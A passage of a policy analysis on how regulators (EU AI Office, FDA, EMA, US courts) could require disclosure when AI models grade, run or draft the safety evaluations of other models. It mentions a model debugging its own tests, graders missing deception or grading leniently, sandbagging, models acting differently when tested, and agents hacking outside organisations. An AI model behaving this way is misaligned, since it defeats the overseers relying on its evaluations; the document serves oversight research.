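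The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, poses a more direct threat to a New York rule on AI-produced evidence. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A duty to disclose AI's role in a safety assessment would almost certainly be a new obligation in risk transparency. But on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet released the full text. If the federal law did not cover AI-produced evidence, New York could argue that its rule was more protective, though a developer might reply that the rule added paperwork without adding protection.

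The industry wants a single standard. At a panel on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group argued that inconsistent state requirements would be particularly expensive for smaller businesses. A Utah legislator on the same panel objected to a proposed three-year limit on state rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) think the direction of federal AI policy is still unclear and that the states may move faster.

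## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to explain to a regulator how they ran and scored their safety tests. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act expressly requires this. But the Code does not expressly require developers to identify an AI that ran or scored the tests, so whether they must do so depends largely on how the regulator interprets the Code's fairly general wording.

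### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Systemic risk comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale.

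Independent experts wrote the Code to give developers a detailed way of meeting these duties, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the act. Developers may also comply in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The regulator therefore enforces the act, not the Code. A signatory that left something out of a report would weaken its claim to have met Article 55, but it would not automatically be fined.

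OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the European Commission's list of signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign the Code.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum is at least 3% of annual revenue, compared with 0.2% per violation under SB 53.

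### What the reported model did, and what other models did to it

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code specify the report's contents, Measure 7.6 covers updates, and Measure 7.7 covers delivery to the AI Office.

Measure 7.1(2) comes closest to mentioning AI-produced safety evidence. The report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a developer that uses the model as a grader must report that use.

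However, Measure 7.1(2) covers only the work done by the model being reported on. When Claude Opus 4.5 graded Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the grading would have belonged in a report on Opus 4.5. The measure would not have required the report on Opus 4.6 to disclose which model had graded it.

The AI Office could try to fill this gap by reading the predecessor's report, but that report would have been written before the test and might contain only a general statement that the developer expected to use the model in evaluations. Some graders would have no report at all, because Model Reports cover only models with systemic risk that a developer places on the market. This excludes small specialised classifiers and models kept for internal use. Models released before August 2025 also have a transition period.

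The measure covers a model that helps with its own evaluation. A Model Report would therefore have to describe Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own tests. SB 53 does not clearly require such a description. The Code does not specify how much detail is needed, so a single paragraph like the one in Anthropic's system card might be enough.

### How the developer ran and scored its tests

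Measure 7.3(1)(e) is the provision most relevant to disclosing which AI evaluated the reported model. It requires the developer to provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The developer must also describe how it conducted the evaluations, what tasks they involved, how it scored them and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human baselines.

The statement "we scored each transcript from 0 to 10" describes the scale but not how the scoring was done, so a developer should probably also disclose that an AI did it. It is less clear that the developer would have to name the AI. The measure does not mention graders, versions or instructions, and the Code requires only detail proportionate to the risk. But the report must contain "any information relevant to understanding" the results, and *BenchBench-Protocol* found that changing the grader could move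 a model's score across a plausible cut-off. By its own terms, the Code is also to be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The better reading is that a developer must name the grader whenever a different one could plausibly have changed the conclusion, though a developer could still defend the narrower reading until the AI Office rejects it.

Measure 7.3(1)(f) requires the developer to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, as well as any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 involved about 2,400 investigations, so five would be roughly 0.2% of the total. If a grader misjudged 10% of transcripts, five random ones would include at least one mistake about 41% of the time. If it misjudged 1%, the chance would fall to 5%, and the AI Office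 would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a mistake. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of samples, but it has to know that they are worth requesting.

The samples may also omit the grader's scores and reasons. The phrase "inputs and outputs" could include them, but the Code's examples are completions, generations and trajectories, which more naturally describe what the tested model did. With only the conversations, AI Office staff could grade them again but could not see where their grades differed from those of the developer's grader.

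### From the evidence to the decision

Measure 7.2(1) requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to explain its safety margins. These margins must allow for uncertainty in the assessment, and the Code gives the past accuracy of similar assessments as an example. An AI grader's known error rate should therefore affect the margin. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, which could include finding that the grader was unreliable.

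Measure 7.2(3) requires the developer to describe how it decided to proceed, including whether input from outside parties informed the decision, and whether and how input from independent external evaluators did. The description need not expressly cover advice from an AI. If an AI wrote the safety argument and executives approved it after reading a summary, a full description would include the AI's role. But the developer could argue that the executives made the decision and the AI only supplied evidence.

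The Code is clearer than SB 53 about who counts as an outside evaluator. It defines an independent external party as a "natural or legal person" free from the developer's control. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Anthropic used to score transcripts, would not have qualified, because a model is neither a natural nor a legal person and Anthropic was running both.

Measure 7.3(4) does expressly mention other AI models. The developer must give a high-level description of the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including other AI systems. If an older model will generate training data for the new one, the developer should report that. If the older model will only test the new one, this measure does not clearly apply. A developer could argue that because the drafters mentioned other AI models in connection with development, they deliberately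 left them out of the evaluation rules. That argument is fairly weak because Measure 7.3(1)(e) is worded broadly.

Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include a serious incident, a material change in how people use the model, and a development that casts doubt on the original tests. Discovering that a grader had overlooked a kind of deception would probably qualify if the safety argument depended on that grader's scores. A much better grader might also trigger an update, because the Code's examples include material improvements in evaluation methods. Anthropic rescores older models when it updates its grading criteria, so a much worse score for an older model could require it to update that model's report. Developers must also update the reports on their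 most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The developer gives the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The AI Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the developer provides an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not describe how the developer scored its tests, so the AI Office may have the developer's conclusion for up to three weeks before it receives that description.

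### What Appendix 3 demands of a grader model

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These standards apply to the whole evaluation, so they cover grading even when an AI does it, although the appendix does not mention AI graders.

An evaluation has internal validity if its results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from flaws that could undermine them. Samwald and colleagues suggest several ways to demonstrate this, including large samples, detailed inspection of transcripts, and repeated runs in which the tester changes individual parts of the evaluation. The grader is one such part, so a developer could score the same transcripts with a second model and report where the two disagreed. They also suggest guarding against biased labels by blinding annotators or reporting how often they agree. This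 suggestion in the glossary applies particularly to human annotators, but an AI grader can also favour a familiar name. For an AI grader, the equivalent of annotator agreement would be how often it agrees with people. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does not report this for any group of tests described earlier.

External validity means that a model's behaviour in a test is a suitable guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A developer can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. If an AI plays the user or simulates the tools, its mistakes are among those differences. Astra could notice inaccuracies in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tools, and a developer should report problems of this sort.

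To make an evaluation reproducible, a developer needs to keep the data, code and conditions the same. The conditions surely include the grader's exact version and instructions. A name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not be enough to identify the grader if it could refer to several versions. The developer could demonstrate reproducibility even with a grader that the public cannot use, such as one of Anthropic's helpful-only models, because it can release the materials to the AI Office securely.

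The Code gives all these methods as examples, so developers can demonstrate rigour in other ways. A developer that never compared its grader's judgments with a person's would have a weak case for internal validity, but the AI Office could not cite a sentence in the Code that requires the comparison.

Appendix 3 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and to have adequate staff, computing power and time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. If staff let a model debug the tests used to evaluate it because of time pressure, as Anthropic's staff did in February, the AI Office would have reason to ask whether they had enough time.

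Two limits weaken these standards. First, during development, signatories may run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, that do not have to meet Appendix 3. An AI-graded test that helps a company decide to continue training might therefore not have to meet the standards, although the full assessment before release would. Second, Appendix 3 requires developers to minimise the risk that the tested model deliberately underperforms, but it has no matching rule about a grader that is deliberately lenient. Elsewhere, the Code treats AI models as possible insider threats, but the protection it lists against sabotage is checking training data for tampering, which would not reveal a deliberately lenient grade.

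### A worked Model Report

Suppose a developer wants to release Model B. Its predecessor, Model A, played the user in 2,000 simulated conversations with Model B and scored each one for deception and sabotage. Model A flagged 24 of them, or 1.2%, as serious, and drafted an argument that severe misalignment was unlikely. Model B itself fixed some bugs in the testing software. Staff then read the 24 flagged conversations and agreed that all were serious. They also read a random sample of 100 of the others and found two cases of serious misbehaviour that Model A had missed. Senior leaders read Model A's draft and a summary of the human checks, and approved the release.

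This test is relevant to loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The table shows what a complete Model Report would contain and what the developer could omit without clearly breaching the Code.

| Measure | Complete report | What the developer could omit |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1: description and use | B fixed bugs in its own tests and will grade its successor | A's work on B, which belongs in A's own report |
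| 7.2(1) and (2): justification | The safety argument, a margin for A's errors, and a warning that the argument fails if A is unreliable | The fact that A drafted the argument |
| 7.2(3): decision | Who decided, what they read, and how A's draft and any outside evaluators influenced them | Arguably A's influence, because the text mentions only outside parties |
| 7.3(1)(e): method and results | A's exact version and instructions, the 24 flags and the two missed cases | On a narrow reading, A's name, version and instructions, but not the missed cases |
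| 7.3(1)(f): samples | Five random conversations with A's scores and reasons, and any others that shaped the conclusion | On a narrow reading, A's scores and reasons; more random samples unless the AI Office asks |
| 7.3(1)(g): resources | The evaluation team's time, staff and access to B, and how much of the work A did | How much of the work A did |
| 7.3(4): further development | A will generate training data for B and grade the results | A's future grading, because the text covers only development |
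| 7.4: external reports | Any reports from outside evaluators, or the reason for having none | Whether those evaluators used AI, unless their reports mention it |
| 7.5: wider risk landscape | B's reasoning is harder to read than A's was, which makes A's grades less reliable | Arguably the effect on A's grades |
| 7.6: updates | A new version if staff learn that A overlooks a type of deception | Grading errors too small to undermine the justification |
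| 7.7: delivery | The full report by the time of release | The scoring method for up to 15 business days, if the AI Office accepts a delay |

A developer that made all these omissions could write that it had tested B in 2,000 simulated conversations, using an automated grader, and that its leaders had found the risk acceptable. This would be accurate, but it would not reveal that B's predecessor had run the test, scored it and drafted the conclusion.

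The two missed cases are the hardest result to justify leaving out. If A missed serious misbehaviour in 2 of 100 conversations, it probably missed about 40 among the 1,976 it had passed, which would make the overall rate about 3.2% instead of 1.2%. The sample is small, so the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 140. Information that could almost triple the main result is clearly relevant to understanding it. But a developer that had not checked the other conversations would have nothing to report, so under the Code, as under SB 53, a less careful company can have less to disclose.

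Because SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments, California's regulator would receive much less than the AI Office, which gets detailed results, scoring methods and samples. The European public, however, may see less than the Californian public, because the Code requires a published summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, while SB 53 requires a transparency report for every new frontier model. California's regulator may also learn sooner about a model that a company uses only internally, since a Model Report is not due until the model goes on the market.

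### Guidance and information requests since August

The Code appears to have kept its July 2025 text, but the Commission has published guidance on its rules about who at a company is responsible for systemic risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, includes a checklist for assigning four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The checklist helps identify a responsible person when an AI-graded test turns out to be wrong, but it does not establish how much of the evidence that person should have read.

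The AI Office has also begun sending developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) date the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, also says that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

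According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The questions about external evaluations are the most relevant to AI-produced evidence, but they concern who outside the company tested a model, and the answers would not necessarily reveal which AI the company used for its own tests.

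Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over summer incidents in which agents had hacked outside organisations. According to a summary of the article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

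By late November the Commission had asked both companies for further information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI would find it difficult to answer that question fully without discussing AI-produced evidence, because it used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor when measuring how easy Astra is to monitor.

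Information requests could make up for much of what the Model Report rules leave out. Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission can demand any additional information it needs to check compliance with Article 55. In each request, it must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. The AI Office could therefore ask a developer to list the AI systems that wrote, ran or graded each test, without first revising the Code. It would also be easier to prove that the developer's answer was false than to prove that a statement like "our safety team assessed the model" was misleading. If the answers were inadequate, the Commission could evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

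Some EU lawmakers and the Commission disagree about how early these powers apply. Four members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU can enforce the act from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market. The dispute matters more for a model that a company uses internally and never sells than for a released model, whose Model Report has to describe the tests that came before release.

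The AI Office also has limited capacity to check what it receives. It has about 125 staff, and the EU needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing, as The New Indian Express reported. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including evaluation results. For AI-graded tests, the EU would need enough technical staff to request several hundred transcripts, grade them independently and compare the scores with the developer's.

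Employees could help the AI Office decide what to investigate. The Office has opened a channel through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report problems anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, whom a company may hire to check the grades an AI assigns.

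## Drug regulation: reporting AI models used as evidence

The drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers what companies should tell the FDA when they use AI to produce information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug or biological product, such as a vaccine.

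The guidance still appears to be a draft. In mid-2026 the FDA's web page for it was labelled "Not for implementation", and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it in a timeline as "still pending finalization". *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July the drug centre announced plans for a separate, supplemental guideline on AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. Even a final version of the current draft would not bind anyone, since "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

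### Model influence and decision consequence

The framework has seven steps. The company, which the FDA calls the sponsor, first states the question of interest, meaning the question or decision that the AI model will address. Second, it defines the context of use, which covers what the model will do, how the sponsor will use its output, and whether other evidence will help answer the question. Third, it assesses model risk, the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm.

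Model risk combines two factors. Model influence is the contribution of the AI's evidence relative to other evidence on the same question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm a wrong answer could cause, and the FDA recommends considering both the severity and the probability of that harm. The sponsor rates the two factors independently, and the risk rises with either. A model's sophistication therefore doesn't determine its risk.

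The draft illustrates this with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Some participants turned out to be at low risk. For a new trial, the sponsor wants to use an AI model to predict each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home instead of monitoring them in hospital. The model alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. The consequence of a mistake is also high, because someone could have a life-threatening reaction at home. The model risk is therefore high.

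Drug B is an injectable medicine that comes in vials holding several doses. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. Badly filled vials could lead to medication errors, so the consequence of a mistake is again high. But staff also measure the volume in a representative sample from each batch before releasing it. Because of this independent check, the draft rates the AI's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

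If the manufacturer stopped measuring the samples, the AI system would be just as accurate, but it would be the only evidence that the vials were properly filled. Its influence would become high, and so would the model risk. The FDA might then ask for all the technical information on its list and more. Measuring the samples does not lower the decision consequence, because the FDA wants sponsors to rate the consequence without regard to how they use the model.

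The low rating for Drug B depends on how good the independent check is, and the draft does not specify a sample size. If one vial in 200 were misfilled and the AI passed every misfilled vial, a random sample of 50 vials would include at least one of them only about 22% of the time. Sampling would quickly reveal a badly adjusted camera that misjudged a large share of the vials, but it is much less likely to catch rare errors.

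### The plan, the report and the verdict

In the fourth step, the sponsor writes a plan to establish the model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its performance for that use. For a high-risk model, the plan could cover its inputs, outputs and architecture, the data used to develop it, how people labelled those data, and how the sponsor tracked versions. The sponsor should test the model on data not used in development and compare its predictions with what happened. If a reference method supplied the correct answers in the test data, the sponsor should also summarise how well that method performs.

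Two of the recommendations would be particularly useful for AI safety tests. Every performance estimate should come with a confidence interval, and if a person works with the model, the sponsor should measure how well the person and the model perform together. So a sponsor could not add a human reviewer to Drug A's trial and just assume that the reviewer would catch the model's mistakes.

The amount of detail depends on the model risk, and for some low-risk models the FDA may ask for very little. The FDA encourages sponsors to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it before the fifth step, which is carrying out the plan. Sponsors can then find out whether the agency considers a test inadequate before they spend money on it.

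The sixth step is to write a credibility assessment report, which gives the results and describes any deviations from the plan. The report is not necessarily public. The sponsor should discuss with the FDA whether to include it in a submission or keep it available for the agency to request, for example during an inspection.

Finally, the sponsor or the FDA decides whether the model is adequate for its stated use. If it isn't, the sponsor can add other kinds of evidence, which lowers the model's influence. The sponsor can also test the model more rigorously, add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use. The FDA also wants sponsors to monitor models that remain in use, since performance can change when new data differ from the training data. Changing the model may require repeating parts of the assessment.

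A favourable verdict covers only the use the sponsor described. The FDA takes the same approach to alternatives to animal testing, including computer models. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the agency's database of these methods includes a warning that a method's appearance in an earlier review does not amount to general approval. By the same reasoning, evidence that a grader model reliably spots requests for help with weapons would not establish that it can spot deception.

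### What falls outside the guidance

The draft does not cover AI in drug discovery. A sponsor can use AI to propose a molecule without explaining how the AI chose it, presumably because later studies have to show whether the molecule is safe and effective.

It also excludes AI used only to make operations more efficient, such as by allocating resources or drafting a regulatory submission, provided that this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A frontier developer might cite this exclusion to avoid disclosing that an AI wrote its safety case. The comparison would be weak if the AI had decided how to weigh conflicting results, because that step can introduce what Bowkis and colleagues call an aggregation-level failure, even when each result is sound. The exclusion would fit much better if the AI had only edited the wording.

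### Stricter rules for pivotal trials in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* in September 2024. The paper uses "high patient risk" for systems that affect patient safety and "high regulatory impact" for those with a substantial effect on regulatory decisions. As in the FDA's draft, the risk depends partly on how much influence the AI has. The applicant is responsible for ensuring that every model and dataset is fit for its purpose.

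When a clinical trial uses AI in either of these ways, the EMA may ask for the full model architecture, the training data, and logs from development, validation and testing. It may not need all of this if it has already qualified the method, meaning accepted it for that specific use.

The strictest rules concern pivotal trials, the late-stage trials that provide the main evidence for approval. Before anyone unblinds the data, the sponsor must freeze its models and document them in the trial's statistical plan. If the sponsor changes a model after opening the dataset, the EMA treats the results as post hoc and unsuitable for confirming that the drug works. The EMA encourages sponsors to publish their models before a pivotal trial so that others can review them.

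A similar rule would suit AI-graded safety tests. A developer would fix the grader's version, instructions and pass mark before seeing any scores. *BenchBench-Protocol* found that scores can shift with the grader, so a developer that chose its grader afterwards could pick one that gave a more convenient result. It could still regrade the transcripts with a second model to look for mistakes, but it would have to report both sets of scores.

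The EMA also goes further than the FDA's draft by expecting close human supervision when companies use AI to draft or review a medicine's official product information, because language models can produce plausible errors.

In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA published ten joint principles (EMA, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, 2026). They include a well-defined context of use, and validation and oversight in proportion to the risk. Under the principles, companies should document the origin of their data, the processing steps and their analytical decisions so that others can trace and verify them. Under the last principle, the intended audience, including patients, should get plain-language information about an AI's use, performance and limitations. This is closer to public disclosure than anything in the FDA's seven steps. The principles are not formal guidance,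 but Bleifer thinks they signal what future guidance will contain (*FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, 2026).

### Objections and delays

The European drug industry's trade association, EFPIA, accepts risk-based oversight and wants rules that are consistent across countries, don't duplicate one another, and depend on how a company uses a model. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that EFPIA was still asking the EMA for risk-based guidance on AI models in mid-2026, which suggests that it did not think the reflection paper had settled the matter. EMA officials met industry representatives in October, but ICT&health's *Zoektocht naar Europese regels voor AI in geneesmiddelenonderzoek* (2026) describes the initiative behind the meeting as a discussion forum that introduces no new binding requirements.

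Staff departures at the FDA have added to the uncertainty in the United States. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency had lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact for questions, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who was leading the agency-wide work on AI.

The framework also leaves a lot to judgement. The draft gives no numerical boundary between low and high influence, and the rating is first proposed by the sponsor, which benefits from a lower one. Early discussion with the FDA is the main protection against a rating that is too low, but the draft encourages this discussion without requiring it.

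### Applying the framework to an AI safety test

Anthropic's scan of its training environments shows how a frontier developer could apply the framework. The question of interest was whether any environment encouraged power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the reading, so its influence on the answer was high. The consequence was also high, because a wrong answer could have led Anthropic to train a model to seek power.

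For a high-risk use, the FDA's framework would call for much more than the basic description of the grader that Anthropic published. Under the framework, Anthropic would have tested Opus 4.5 on environments that people had already judged to encourage power-seeking, and reported how many it caught. It would also have reported the scan's exact failure rate, which METR obtained only by asking.

But the rating depends on the question. The scan was only one piece of evidence about whether Claude Opus 4.6 posed a serious sabotage risk, so it had much less influence on that broader question. A developer could therefore reduce what it had to disclose by framing the question broadly. Early consultation would let a regulator agree on the question in advance, which makes it one of the most useful parts of the framework to copy.

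Model influence also needs some adaptation when much of the other evidence comes from AI. The FDA's definition handles the simplest case, because it weighs everything derived from one model against the rest of the evidence. A single grader that scored ten tests would have high influence even if no one test mattered much. But ten graders from the same family could each count as a separate model with modest influence, although they might all miss the same problem. Drug B's manufacturer checks the AI by physically measuring the liquid, which is much more independent than checking the images with another version of the same AI. A safety regulator should therefore assess related models together, and could use the same measure of influence to help define reliance.

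Early consultation would have to be quick. METR had ten business days for its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5, and a schedule like that would leave little time to negotiate a validation plan for each model. A developer could instead consult the regulator about a grader before using it on several models, much as the EMA qualifies a method for a specific use. The developer would need to consult the regulator again when it changed the grader, which Anthropic and OpenAI do fairly often.

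### Approval, reviewers and patients

A drug company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine, so it has a strong reason to follow even non-binding advice about evidence. Frontier developers do not need a regulator's approval to release a model in California, New York or the EU, so an AI regulator that only recommended a credibility report could not count on receiving one, let alone before the developer decided to release the model.

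The FDA also has its own reviewers, who can question a sponsor's analysis before the agency decides. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable role, and the EU AI Office has limited capacity for such work. Human review at the FDA may be changing. Bilodeau reported that the agency has introduced Elsa, a language model that helps staff write and summarise reports, and announced plans for AI agents to support pre-approval reviews. The draft guidance is addressed to companies, so it does not require the FDA to disclose its own use of these tools.

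The biggest difference from AI safety testing is that the sponsor of Drug A can check the model's predictions against the participants who had the reaction. After approval, reports of side effects can reveal mistakes that the trials missed. An AI developer testing whether a grader can recognise a scheming model has no comparable set of confirmed cases, and waiting for real harm would defeat the purpose of the test.

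Developers can create some test cases themselves, as Anthropic did in the trial where its automated audit caught seven of ten instructed behaviours. The FDA's draft would call for a confidence interval, which would be about 35% to 93% for seven successes in ten. More trials would narrow that range, but they would not establish that the audit works equally well on a model that developed a goal by itself and was trying to conceal it. The draft warns about biased data, opaque methods, uncertain outputs and performance that changes over time, but it does not address a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

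The models in the FDA's examples also have much narrower tasks than a grader that reads long transcripts and judges intent. The agency is still working out how to assess general-purpose systems, even in medicine. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a possible approach to medical devices that use generative AI. The approach draws on how physicians train and qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests, and clinical evidence would then have to confirm that it performed as intended.

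## Courts and company audits: rules for machine-generated evidence

US federal judges screen expert opinions before a jury hears them. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The judge must find that each requirement is more likely than not met. An expert who used an AI tool must also defend the tool's reliability.

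A party may be able to avoid this test by not calling an expert. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules of evidence, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such a witness. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) includes a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

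### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same opinion from a human witness would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions. A judge could admit the machine's evidence only if it met those conditions too. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee gave the example of an AI diagnostic report, offered in a malpractice case, which concluded that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

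At present, a party offering AI output as evidence usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, as National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) explains. Evidence is authentic if it is what the party claims it is, so a report can be authentic even if the program that produced it is often wrong. Disclosure about safety tests can likewise establish where a score came from without showing that the score is right, as when a developer names only its grader model and version.

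The committee received 59 written comments by its February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. Others thought the draft was too narrow because it applied only when a party admitted that a machine had produced the evidence, so it did not address deepfakes. Some objected that poorer litigants could not afford experts to analyse complex AI systems.

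Some also worried that the rule might encourage parties to do without an expert, since it set out a way to admit AI output without one. One witness at the hearings held by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) wanted standards written for machines rather than standards that borrow the language of human expertise. The committee saw a problem with this, because the same AI output would then face different rules depending on whether an expert presented it.

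The Justice Department and a federal public defender disagreed about whether AI evidence offered without an expert was already a problem. The department cast the only vote against publishing the draft and later forecast "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, the department's representative described such evidence as an anticipated problem that had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, the public defender, told the same meeting that defenders were already seeing it. She thought software that only copies a phone's contents might need no expert, but that an AI tool that infers relationships from those contents is doing an expert's work. Safety regulators could draw the same distinction between a log of the files a model opened, which is more like the phone copy,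 and a grader's view that the model meant to deceive, which is more like the inference.

After reading the comments, the committee settled on a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and requires a party to give the other side reasonable notice. It drops the exemption for instruments, but the rule would not apply to facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

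The note with the draft lists what a judge should consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, although a party could still get it admitted with studies showing a low error rate.

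The committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment until it had heard from technical experts. Its members met in Boston on 15 October and struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

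### What a declaration of AI use leaves out

Some judges have imposed a much simpler requirement on lawyers' own filings. In 2023, lawyers in New York submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, then ordered lawyers in his court to certify either that generative AI had not drafted any part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it had drafted. Other judges issued similar orders, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas considered such a rule and declined to adopt it.

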